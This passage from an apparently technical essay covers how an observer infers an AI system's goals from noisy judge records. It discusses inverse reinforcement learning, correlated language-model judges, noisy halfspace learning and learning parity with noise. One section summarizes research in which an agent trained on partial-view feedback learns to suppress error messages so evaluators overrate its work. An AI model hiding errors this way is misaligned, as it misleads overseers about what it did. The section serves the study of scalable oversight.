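The errors shrink large values more than small ones, so the observer concludes that two credentials outweigh a warning. The observer expects the system to approve 67 percent of requests with all three features, but it approves 27 percent. Seeing more single-feature requests would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. The observer would discover the mistake by checking a log of requests with all three features.

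*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that a reward inferred with a Boltzmann model is guaranteed to rank policies much as the true reward does if and only if the agent behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational agent with a slightly different reward would.

The paper also proves that a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. With β = 1, a system that gains 0.001 from approving a request will approve 50.025 percent of the time, while one that loses 0.001 will approve 49.975 percent of the time. Their goals are exact opposites and as far apart as the paper's measure allows. Yet a judge that misreads 1 percent of approvals and 1.1 percent of refusals would make the second system look like the first. The theorem shows that no model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward can exclude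 such cases. A small mistake about how the environment responds to actions can have the same effect on the inferred reward.

These are worst cases, and the system in the approval example is almost indifferent. The same judge could not disguise a system that approves 90 percent of requests. The paper suggests restricting the rewards the observer considers so that the troublesome pairs do not arise, but warns that the true reward must be among those that remain.

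### Evaluators who see only part of the behavior

Some evaluators make errors because they cannot see everything the system does. This matters especially in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Evaluators compare pairs of runs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and developers train the system to maximize that reward. If the evaluators see everything and choose by the Boltzmann formula, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every run, up to a constant that is the same for all runs.

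In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only a log. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages. When a package is missing from the log, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed, and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent learns to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the evaluator finds annoying. A very suspicious evaluator may assume that a log with no message means the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to turn on detailed logging anyway.

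Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, because the agent increases how much the evaluator overestimates its work. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, when training rejects a truly optimal policy and wrongly selects another, the selected policy must show at least one of these faults compared with the optimal one.

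These logs contain no random noise, and more comparisons would lead to the same policies. Training also makes the evaluator's errors more common, because it moves the system toward the behavior that the evaluator misjudges. An error rate measured before training may therefore be too low afterward.

A program given an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes infer the reward correctly despite the noise. Lang and colleagues show that the evaluator's comparisons then determine the total reward of every run, except for changes that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and the evaluator considers both equally likely. If the comparisons imply an average value of 5, the two cases may be worth 5 each, or 0 and 10. The logging example has no such ambiguity, and small mistakes about the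 evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

Lang and colleagues tested each example at two settings with simulated evaluators. The standard method found the best policy in none of the four cases, and a method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback did not determine which policy was best.

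They also consider an evaluator whose view is noisy but complete, meaning that different runs always lead to different distributions of observations. If the evaluator reasons correctly from these observations and considers every run possible, the comparisons still determine the total rewards. The problem in their examples therefore comes from missing information, and adding random noise to a complete view would not cause the same problem.

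Specifying an evaluator's beliefs about every possible course of events would be impractical. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing those beliefs with a smaller number of features. In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching a video sometimes thought it had succeeded when it was only in front of the ball. If the program's model of the evaluators included this mistaken belief, it could attribute their approval to grasping.

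Lang and Forré assume that a run's value is a weighted sum of its features. Feedback then determines the value of every run if each combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believe they see. Since nobody has a list of the features people use, Lang and Forré suggest deriving one from the internal representations of large AI models. The proposal is theoretical, and they describe it as preliminary.

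### Three independent judges

When the judges can see everything but have unknown error rates, an observer can estimate the rates by comparing several judges. Suppose three of them read the same transcripts, and each is equally likely to misread an approval and a refusal. Suppose also that for any given true outcome, one judge's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

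2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (1 − 2η₁)(1 − 2η₂).

| Judges | Agreement rate | 2 × (agreement rate) − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 70% | 0.40 |
| B and C | 65% | 0.30 |

To find A's error rate, the observer multiplies the two values that involve A and divides by the third. This gives 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, which equals (1 − 2η)², where η is A's error rate. If A is right more often than wrong, η is 10 percent. The same calculation gives 20 percent for B and 25 percent for C, and none of it requires knowing the true outcome of any transcript.

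The method also works when judges misread approvals and refusals at different rates. The unknowns are then the true approval rate and two error rates for each of the three judges, seven in total. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations provide seven independent numbers. Two judges would provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem implies that the solution for three judges is unique, apart from swapping the two labels, if both outcomes occur and every judge's verdict depends on the true outcome.

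*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces the practice of estimating error rates without known answers to at least 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene published their procedure. The procedure starts with a guess about each true outcome, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each judge's error rates from these guesses, uses the rates to revise the probability of each outcome, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

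Independent judges would solve both problems from the start of this section. Three judges that each catch every real case but flag about 1 percent of harmless records would all flag the same harmless record only about once in a million. In 3,000 records, a behavior that occurs 0.1 percent of the time would produce about three unanimous flags and false alarms would produce almost none, so it would hardly matter whether the false-alarm rate was 0.9 or 1.1 percent. In the other problem, two judges that each misread 27 percent of a perfectly consistent system's choices would agree on only 61 percent of transcripts, whereas perfect judges of a random system would always agree.

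The method identifies only recording errors. Even if perfect judges established what the system did in every transcript, that would not help solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

### When judges share errors

This method depends on conditional independence. Suppose each of the three judges misreads 20 percent of transcripts, but A and B always make the same mistakes, while C's mistakes are independent of theirs. A and B then agree with each other every time and with C on 68 percent of transcripts. The calculation gives an error rate of zero for A and B and 32 percent for C. If all three judges made the same mistakes, the calculation would give each of them an error rate of zero.

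Even a few shared errors can hide a rare behavior or make an absent one seem present. Suppose the behavior never occurs, but 0.1 percent of records contain a harmless phrase that triggers all three judges. The log would have exactly the same statistics as one in which the behavior occurs in 0.1 percent of records, even though only about one in eleven of each judge's false alarms would be shared.

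Language models are likely to share errors. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out, they have training data and model families in common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the result with nine models on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth,

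n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

gives 2.2 for the nine judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

An observer could model the shared errors, but this adds more unknowns than the verdicts can determine. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* shows that with no limit on how the errors can depend on each other, the observer can at best find a range for the true rate. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) gets a single value by adding other measurements of the same quality and assuming that a single common factor causes all the shared error. According to the paper, this assumption can't be tested, and judges built on the same base model or prompt may share further errors, which the method would attribute to the wrong cause.

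More data of the same kind will not reveal the shared errors either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines how to separate a judge's bias from the real quality of the texts it compares. Increasing the number of texts from 8 to 40, with up to 6,320 comparisons, did not make up for the lack of a suitable design, but comparing paired versions of the same text worked. The paper also recommends checking any correction against a small set of comparisons with trusted answers before using it.

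## Random and worst-case errors when goals are weighted sums

If a goal is a weighted sum of features and every record is accurate, a program can quickly find weights that fit all the records. If some records are wrong, the difficulty of finding weights depends more on which records are wrong than on how many.

### One inequality per record

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the points that the approval system gives for a verified identity, a manager's sign-off and customer data. The observer doesn't know these weights, but each log entry narrows them down. Six error-free entries might look like this:

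| Features present | Entry | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Approved | w₁ > 0 |
| Sign-off | Approved | w₂ > 0 |
| Customer data | Declined | w₃ ≤ 0 |
| Identity, customer data | Declined | w₁ + w₃ ≤ 0 |
| Sign-off, customer data | Declined | w₂ + w₃ ≤ 0 |
| All three | Approved | w₁ + w₂ + w₃ > 0 |

The true weights of 3, 2 and −4 satisfy all six conditions, as do many other sets of weights. Finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. An agent's choice of one plan over another also gives one linear inequality, because if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a plan is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals.

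Suppose the judge misrecords the first entry as "declined", which implies w₁ ≤ 0. Adding this to the fifth condition gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ ≤ 0, which contradicts the sixth, so no weights fit the log. The observer knows that at least one of the first, fifth and sixth entries is wrong but can't tell which, because removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. Without the fifth entry, weights of −1, 3 and −1 fit, and without the sixth, −1, 1 and −2 fit. Other errors cause no contradiction, so the observer can't detect them from the log. For example, if the judge had misrecorded only the sixth entry, weights of 1, 1 and −3 would fit the whole log.

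With more records, the observer can look for the weights that contradict the fewest entries. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 entries to discard out of 1,000, which is too many to try. A better approach is to try every way a weighted sum can split the requests into approvals and refusals. For 1,000 different requests with numerical features, there are at most about a million such splits if there are three features, but up to about 10⁸⁴ if there are 50. A practical method for many features therefore has to use some property of the errors.

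### Errors at a constant rate

Computer scientists call a rule based on a weighted sum a halfspace, because it divides the space of possible requests along a flat boundary. If the judge flips every entry independently with the same probability η, a program can still learn a halfspace in polynomial time.

The reason is easiest to see with a penalty that Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, use. Let t be a request's total under some candidate weights. If the weights get the entry wrong, the penalty is (1 − λ)|t|, and if they get it right, the penalty is −λ|t|. The expected penalty is therefore

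(e − λ)|t|,

where e is the chance that the entry contradicts the weights.

When λ equals η, the true weights have an expected penalty of zero on every request. They contradict an entry only when the judge has flipped it, so e = η. On a request where other weights lead to the wrong decision, e = 1 − η and the expected penalty is (1 − 2η)|t|, so no weights can do better than the true ones. The penalty is also a convex function of the weights, so a program can approach the minimum by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the penalty. The method needs a small change to avoid the useless solution in which every weight is zero.

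This method can be very slow if many requests have totals close to zero, because misjudging them adds almost nothing to the penalty. Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala solved this problem in 1996 in *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy linear threshold functions*. Their program first removes a small fraction of outliers, so that under any weights the largest total is at most polynomially larger than a typical one. It then uses a variant of the Perceptron, a method that adjusts the weights after each mistake, to find rules that are right noticeably more than half the time. Finally, it combines these rules.

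Their result holds for any distribution of requests and any η below one half. With high probability, the learned rule disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction ε of requests. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, the number of bits that describe a request, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η). An algorithm published in 1997 gives the same kind of guarantee and returns a single set of weights.

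Randomness in the system's own choices can be just as manageable if the observer knows its form, for example when the system is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about d/ε² records are enough to estimate the approval probabilities with a mean squared error of at most ε, where d is the number of features. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and the logarithm of the largest possible weights.

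The approvals of a very consistent system, which has large weights, are therefore not much harder to predict, although measuring the strength of its preferences can take exponentially many records. These results are compatible because the theorem is about approval probabilities. Totals of 10 and 20 both lead to approval almost every time, so confusing them hardly affects the predictions.

### Error rates that vary from case to case

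Real judges find some transcripts harder to read than others. Under Massart noise, each request x has its own flip probability η(x). The observer knows only that none of these probabilities exceeds some η below one half.

The rule is still identifiable, because the correct entry is the more likely one for every request. In principle, a number of records polynomial in the number of features is enough to determine weights whose error is within ε of the lowest possible, but computing those weights is difficult.

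The penalty from the previous case no longer works. Suppose η = 0.4, and the judge never misreads clear-cut requests but flips 40 percent of the entries for unclear ones. If a change in the weights causes nine unclear requests with totals of 1 to be misjudged, it adds 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 to the expected penalty. But if the same change raises the total of one clear-cut request by 5, that subtracts 0.4 × 5 = 2. So the weights with the smallest penalty may misjudge most requests. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos prove that no convex penalty reliably does better than guessing.

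Before their paper, no efficient method was guaranteed to get even 51 percent of entries right, even when flip rates were at most 1 percent and the rule was as simple as "approve if any of these features is present". They found one by using the penalty in stages. Even when the weights that minimize the penalty are poor overall, they are reliable for requests whose totals are far enough from zero. The program uses them to predict the decisions on those requests, sets those requests aside and starts again with the rest. With high probability, it produces a rule that disagrees with at most a share η + ε of entries, in time polynomial in the number of features, the number of bits per request and 1/ε. The rule is a list of halfspaces to apply in order, so it predicts decisions without giving one set of weights. A later algorithm returns a single halfspace.

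This guarantee can be far from the best possible. Suppose the judge flips 20 percent of the entries for one request in twenty and makes no other errors. The true rule then disagrees with 1 percent of all entries, but the program is only guaranteed to keep its disagreement near 20 percent.

A better guarantee is probably out of reach. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, base their argument on learning with errors, a problem used in cryptography. The task is to tell whether a list of numbers is random or comes from linear equations with a hidden solution and small errors. They assume that no algorithm can solve this problem with n unknowns in 2^(n^(1−c)) steps, for any constant c > 0. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time program can guarantee an error below some fixed fraction of η. This is true even if η is a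 small constant and the best weights disagree with only a share

2^(−(log N)^(1−ζ))

of entries, where N is the number of features and ζ is any positive constant.

The proof converts each learning-with-errors problem into a log. If the problem's numbers are random, the log's entries are almost unrelated to the features, but if the numbers come from equations, the entries follow a halfspace with a little Massart noise. A program that could learn the halfspace could therefore tell the two cases apart. The evidence that the halfspace is hard to learn rests on the assumption that learning with errors is hard, so an efficient algorithm for learning with errors would remove that evidence.

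Errors that are rare enough do no harm, whatever their pattern. If each request has 50 features, an observer who wants to be right about 95 percent of requests needs on the order of 1,000 records (50/0.05). If far fewer than one record in a thousand is wrong, those 1,000 records probably contain no errors, and linear programming works as before.

### Errors in the worst places

Some errors do not fit even the Massart model. If a judge logs "approved" whenever a refusal opens with thanks, the flip rate for those refusals is 100 percent. Similar errors appear if the system's goal is only approximately a weighted sum, because decisions that no weights can explain look like errors. An observer who can't rule out such patterns can assume only that some weights fit most of the log. Computer scientists call this the agnostic or adversarial setting, since the errors could fall where they do the most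 damage.

Either "approve everything" or "decline everything" will fit at least half of the entries. *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2006) shows that doing better can be infeasible. For any ε > 0, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can always find a halfspace that correctly classifies a share 1/2 + ε of the entries, even when some halfspace correctly classifies a share 1 − ε. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. An "NP-hard" problem can be easy to solve only if P = NP. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra independently proved the same result for yes/no features.

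In the approval log, this means that weights matching 99 percent of entries may exist, but no efficient program is guaranteed to find weights that match even 51 percent.

Feldman and colleagues start their proof with systems of linear equations in which it can be infeasible to find a solution to even 1 percent of the equations, although some solution satisfies 99 percent. They then turn each equation into two records. For example, 2w₁ − w₂ = 3 becomes the records 2w₁ − w₂ > 2.99 and 2w₁ − w₂ < 3.01. Weights that satisfy the equation fit both records, and weights that miss it by more than 0.01 fit exactly one. Weights that miss nearly all the equations by that much therefore fit about half the records.

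*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that the problem remains hard even when the goal is simpler. For any constant ε > 0, even if a rule of the form "approve only if all of these features are present" fits a share 1 − ε of records with yes/no features, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that fits a share 1/2 + ε of them.

These theorems apply only to programs that must return a halfspace. That requirement is reasonable for an observer who wants to know the weights, but one who only wants to predict decisions could accept other rules. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extends the NP-hardness to rules that compare a polynomial of any fixed degree with zero. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that there are no NP-hardness results for programs that may return any rule. It reaches much the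 same conclusion on weaker evidence, because its proof that the task is infeasible assumes that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard.

Worst-case errors can also make two rules impossible to distinguish. If the rules disagree about 1 percent of requests, an adversary who can change 1 percent of the log entries can make one rule's log identical to the other's.

### Testing whether choices fit any utility function

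Economists have found a similar gap between accurate and faulty data when testing whether a shopper's purchases are consistent with maximizing some utility function, which need not be a weighted sum.

Suppose tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two teas and four coffees. Later tea costs $2 and coffee $1, and the shopper spends $10 on four teas and two coffees. On each occasion, the other bundle would have cost only $8. The first purchase implies that the shopper prefers the first bundle, and the second implies the opposite. No utility function that increases with the amount of each drink can explain both purchases.

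To test n purchases for consistency, a program draws an arrow from each purchased bundle to every other one the shopper could have afforded at the time, then looks for cycles. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues report in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* that the basic test takes on the order of n² steps. If the purchases fail, a natural next step is to find the largest subset that passes, whose size economists call the Houtman–Maks index. Finding this subset is NP-hard because any network of nodes and links can be turned into a set of purchases in which two purchases contradict each other exactly when their nodes are linked. The largest consistent subset is then the largest group of nodes with no links between them, and finding that group is a standard NP-hard problem.

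Approximation is hard too. The published version (2013) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of order n^(1−δ) of the best subset, for any δ > 0. A single purchase is always consistent and is within a factor of n of the best, so in the worst case an efficient algorithm can guarantee little improvement over picking one purchase.

But if most of the data are correct, this result is less discouraging than the one for halfspaces, where the problem is hard even when 99 percent of the records fit. When all contradictions are between pairs of purchases, the observer can repeatedly pick a contradictory pair and discard both. At least one purchase in each pair must be discarded anyway, so this removes at most twice as many as necessary. If 5 percent of purchases are wrong, at least 90 percent remain. The guarantee is weaker for longer cycles,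 since the observer may discard all ten purchases in a cycle when removing one would have been enough.

Measuring the errors differently can also make the problem easy. Afriat's efficiency index measures how much every budget must shrink, by the same proportion, for the contradictions to disappear. The tea and coffee purchases score 0.8 because, with less than $8, the buyer could not have afforded the other bundle in either case. Cherchye and colleagues give an exact polynomial-time algorithm for this index. If each purchase may have its own proportion, the problem becomes NP-hard again. However, the index does not show which purchases are wrong, and a single large error can lower it a lot.

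Finding the preference that contradicts the fewest choices can also recover the true preference when errors are random. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) studies an agent that chooses between randomly drawn pairs of options and picks the better one more than half the time. The chance of a mistake may differ from pair to pair, and the observer need not know it. Under some technical conditions, the preference that disagrees with the fewest recorded choices converges to the true one as the number of choices grows. The main condition is that whenever one option is at least as good as another, an arbitrarily small change to the two options can make the first strictly better.

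Recovering a utility function is harder. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, point out that utility functions fitted to more and more choices can fail to approach the true function, even if the full preference would determine it uniquely. They show that this doesn't happen in several standard models of choice under uncertainty if the options pay money and the agent always prefers more. They also give bounds on the number of choices needed when the chance of picking the better option is at least a fixed amount above one half, which is essentially the Massart condition.

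These results concern information, not computation. If the preference is a weighted sum, finding the weights that contradict the fewest choices is the same problem as finding the halfspace that misclassifies the fewest points, which is NP-hard. An observer may therefore know which estimate to trust but be unable to compute it.

### Noisy decisions on a continuous scale

Inverse optimization uses an agent's decisions to infer what it is optimizing. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) gives the example of a homeowner who sets a thermostat by weighing comfort against the cost of energy. An observer sees the outdoor temperature and a noisy record of the setting, and wants to infer the homeowner's preferred temperature and how much weight the homeowner gives to comfort.

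Earlier researchers had shown that such problems can be solved in polynomial time when there is no noise. With noise, the observer looks for the parameters that minimize the average squared distance between the optimal decisions and the recorded ones. Aswani and colleagues prove that finding these parameters is NP-hard in general, even if the agent's own problem and the set of possible parameters are both convex. Their proof uses an agent whose best decision is a product of three unknown parameters, so it does not show that the problem is hard for weighted sums.

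Two existing methods avoid the hard problem by measuring how far each recorded decision is from meeting the mathematical conditions for an optimum. This keeps the calculation convex, but Aswani and colleagues prove that the estimates can converge to the wrong values as data accumulate. They propose two replacements that converge to the correct values. The first searches through possible parameter values and is practical for at most four or five parameters. The second averages out the noise across decisions made in similar situations, then solves a modified problem in polynomial time. It needs many similar decisions, and an approval log with 50 features may contain too few.

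### Worst cases and practical cases

NP-hardness means that no efficient program can solve every case unless P = NP, but the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. In 2007, economists tried to compute the Houtman–Maks index for each of 93 people who had made 50 choices in an experiment. They called the calculation "computationally intensive" and could not find the answer for six people. Heufer and Hjertstrand (2014), in *Consistent Subsets*, solved all 93 cases, each in at most 3.3 seconds, by rewriting the problem as an integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Demuynck and Rehbeck, in *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming*, extended the approach to several related measures.

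The theorem therefore did not reflect how difficult these data were to analyze. Still, fifty choices are very few compared with an AI system's log, and the experiment had only two goods, so every contradiction could be reduced to one between a pair of choices. An answer that can be computed quickly may also be wrong. The economist Dembo estimates that most people in such experiments have error rates between 5 and 14.5 percent, and shows that three common measures of consistency are unreliable estimates of those rates when the records contain errors.

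For halfspaces, researchers have looked for assumptions about the requests that rule out the worst cases. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, polynomial-time algorithms can get within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, even when the errors are adversarial. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) points out that this guarantee is weak when one of the two decisions is rare. Suppose the system approves 1 percent of requests and the judge flips one entry in ten. The true rule disagrees with 10 percent of the log, and "decline everything" disagrees with 10.8 percent, so declining everything is within a constant factor of the best error even though it reveals nothing about the goal.

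Observers can sometimes check these assumptions. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) is part of a line of work on programs that first test the records and guarantee their answer only if the records pass.

Yes/no features are harder because many of the geometric methods used for Gaussian data fail on them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the first fully polynomial-time algorithm for adversarial errors when every combination of features is equally likely. If the best halfspace disagrees with a share opt of entries, the algorithm's output disagrees with at most about opt^(1/25) + ε. For now, this guarantee is useless at realistic error rates. With 1 percent of entries wrong, 0.01^(1/25) is about 0.83, which is worse than guessing. Even ignoring constant factors, the guarantee beats guessing only if fewer than one entry in about 30 million is wrong. The researchers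 say the exponent may be improvable, and the algorithm may do much better than its guarantee.

An older method gets within ε of the best halfspace, but takes on the order of d^(1/ε²) steps, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. For d = 50 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁷⁰ steps. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider this running time close to the best possible, because reducing the power of 1/ε in the exponent would give a faster algorithm for learning parity with noise.

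## Parity rules and the learning parity with noise problem

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the parity version of the approval log. The system approves a request when an odd number of features from a hidden list are present, and each log entry is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. Every combination of the n features is equally likely, and the observer has to find the list from passive records. (An observer who can choose the requests has a much easier problem.)

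Let xᵢ be 1 if a request has feature i, and let cᵢ be 1 if feature i is on the list. With 1 for "approved" and 0 for "declined", the log entry y is

y = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ + e (mod 2),

where e is 1 if the entry is wrong and 0 otherwise. "Mod 2" means that only the oddness of the total counts, so 1 + 1 = 0.

### Finding the list without errors

Suppose there are four features and the log contains four accurate entries:

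| Record | Features present | Entry | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | Declined | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0 |
| B | 1, 2 | Approved | c₁ + c₂ = 1 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | Declined | c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = 0 |
| D | 3, 4 | Declined | c₃ + c₄ = 0 |

Adding two equations cancels every unknown that appears in both. A + B leaves c₃ = 1, and C + D leaves c₂ = 0. Equation B then gives c₁ = 1, and D gives c₄ = 1. The hidden list consists of features 1, 3 and 4.

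This method, Gaussian elimination, takes about n³ steps for n features. The observer needs n records whose equations are independent, meaning that none is a sum of others. With 100 features, 110 random records contain such a set about 99.9 percent of the time, and finding the list then takes about a thousandth of a second.

### How one error spreads

Suppose the judge misrecords D as "approved", so that the last equation becomes c₃ + c₄ = 1. A + B still gives c₃ = 1, but C + D now gives c₂ = 1, so c₁ = 0 and c₄ = 0. The observer concludes that the list consists of features 2 and 3. The one wrong entry changes the inferred values of three of the four unknowns, because the solution for each of them uses equation D.

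The mistake can't be detected from the log, because the list of features 2 and 3 fits all four entries. More records would produce a contradiction but would not show which entry was wrong. The wrong rule disagrees with the correct one on exactly half of all requests, those with an odd number of features 1, 2 and 4. The same is true of any two different parity rules, even if their lists differ by a single feature.

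With more features, the errors accumulate. Solving for one of 100 unknowns means adding about 50 equations on average, and the result is right only if an even number of the 50 entries are wrong. To find the probability of that, give each correct entry the value +1 and each wrong one the value −1. The average value of an entry is (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η. The sum of s entries is correct exactly when the product of their values is +1, and because the errors are independent, the average of the product is (1 − 2η)^s. The sum is therefore correct with probability

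1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2,

a formula that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) prove in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. The observer can repeat the calculation with new records and take the majority result, but the number of repetitions grows quickly. For η = 0.1:

| Entries in the sum | Chance that the sum is correct | Repetitions for two standard errors |
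|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 6 |
| 5 | 66% | 33 |
| 10 | 55% | 340 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 30,000 |
| 50 | 50.0007% | 20 billion |

### Enough information, too many steps

The log itself does not need to be much longer than before. An entry that is wrong with probability η carries at most

1 + η log₂ η + (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

bits of information about the list. For η = 0.1 this is 0.53 bits. A list drawn from 100 features contains 100 bits, one for each feature, so about 190 records are enough in principle. With 250 records, the true list fits the log better than every other list about 99 percent of the time. Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, gives the general pattern at high noise rates, where the number of records needed grows like n/(1 − 2η)². This is the same factor that known recording errors add when the observer only wants to estimate an approval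 rate, and it does not depend on n.

The list that fits best is hard to find. The true list matches about 90 percent of the entries, and any other list matches about 50 percent. If the goal were a weighted sum, weights that were nearly right would fit nearly as well as the true ones, so a program could improve its guess little by little. But a parity list that classifies 99 of 100 features correctly fits no better than a random one, so a program can't use fit to tell whether it is getting closer. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ lists is far too slow.

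Gollakota and Liang (2022) call the change from accurate to noisy parities a "striking phase transition" in *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise*, a paper about a related problem in quantum computing.

### Guessing which records are correct

A faster method than trying every list is to pick n records at random, solve them as if they were all correct, and check the answer against the rest of the log. If all n records are correct and their equations are independent, the answer matches about 90 percent of the other records. Otherwise it almost always matches about half of them, and the observer tries another n records.

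The chance that all n records are correct is (1 − η)^n. For η = 0.1 and a billion steps per second, this gives:

| Features | Chance that all n records are correct | Average time to find the list |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 190 | A tenth of a second |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 2 minutes |
| 200 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 15 months |
| 300 | 1 in 50 trillion | 160,000 years |
| 1,000 | About 10⁻⁴⁶ | More than 10³⁸ years |

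With 100 features, noise increases the time needed to find the parity rule from a thousandth of a second to two minutes, so the exponential growth hardly matters in practice for a log with few features. With 1,000 features, elimination would find the rule in one second without noise, but finding it with noise is infeasible.

The running time depends on the noise rate, η, as much as on the number of features, n. Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, give it as roughly e^(ηn), apart from a polynomial factor. If η = (ln n)/n, then e^(ηn) = n, and the running time is polynomial. With 1,000 features, this noise rate is about 0.7 percent, and about one attempt in 1,000 uses only correct records. If η is a larger fixed multiple of (ln n)/n, the running time is still polynomial, but with a higher power of n.

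The error rate has to fall almost in proportion to 1/n to stay in this easy range. For a million features, (ln n)/n allows about 14 wrong entries per million, so a judge whose error rate stays at 1 percent will leave the range as the number of features grows. The known boundary is also sharp. At η = (ln n)²/n, or 4.8 percent for 1,000 features, only about one attempt in 10²¹ uses no wrong entries. Li, Ren and Zhong (2026) note in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm even for noise rates of (log n)^(1+ε)/n, where ε is a small positive constant.

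### The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm

Ordinary elimination adds too many entries together. With a much longer log, a program can reach the same equations by adding far fewer. Blum and his co-authors do this as follows, where adding two records means adding their features and their entries mod 2:

1. Divide the n features into a blocks of b features each.
2. Group the records by their pattern in the last block. There are at most 2^b groups. In each group, pick one record, add it to all the others and discard it. Since the records in a group agree on the last block, that block now contains only zeros.
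3. Do the same with the second-to-last block, and continue until only the first block can contain ones. Each remaining record is now a sum of 2^(a−1) original records.
4. Look for a remaining record in which only feature 1 is present. Its entry is an estimate of c₁.
5. Repeat with new records and take the majority. Then find the other unknowns in the same way, with the features in a different order.

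With 100 features, the program could use five blocks of 20. It starts with about 5 million records (5 × 2²⁰) and clears four blocks. Each remaining record is then a sum of 16 entries instead of about 50, and at η = 0.1 its entry is correct 51.4 percent of the time. Fewer than 20,000 repetitions are enough to determine each unknown reliably.

Smaller blocks require fewer records but more rounds of addition, and each round doubles the number of entries in the sum. Blum and colleagues balance the two by using about ½ log₂ n blocks. For any fixed noise rate below one half, the number of records and the running time are then both

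2^(O(n/log n)),

where O(n/log n) stands for at most a constant times n/log n. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the algorithm is faster than exponential time but far from polynomial time.

Whether the block method improves on guessing which records are correct depends on the problem's size and noise rate. With 100 features and η = 0.1, this version of the block method needs more than 100 billion records, while guessing needs only 250 records and takes two minutes. With 1,000 features and η = 0.25, guessing would take about 10¹²⁵ attempts. The block method, with five blocks of 200, would need roughly 10⁷² records, which is a far smaller number but still impossible to collect.

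An observer usually cannot collect this many records. Chen and his co-authors report that the best known running time with polynomially many records is 2^(O(n/log log n)), from an algorithm by Vadim Lyubashevsky. The exponent in this bound is even closer to n.

### Why methods based on averages fail

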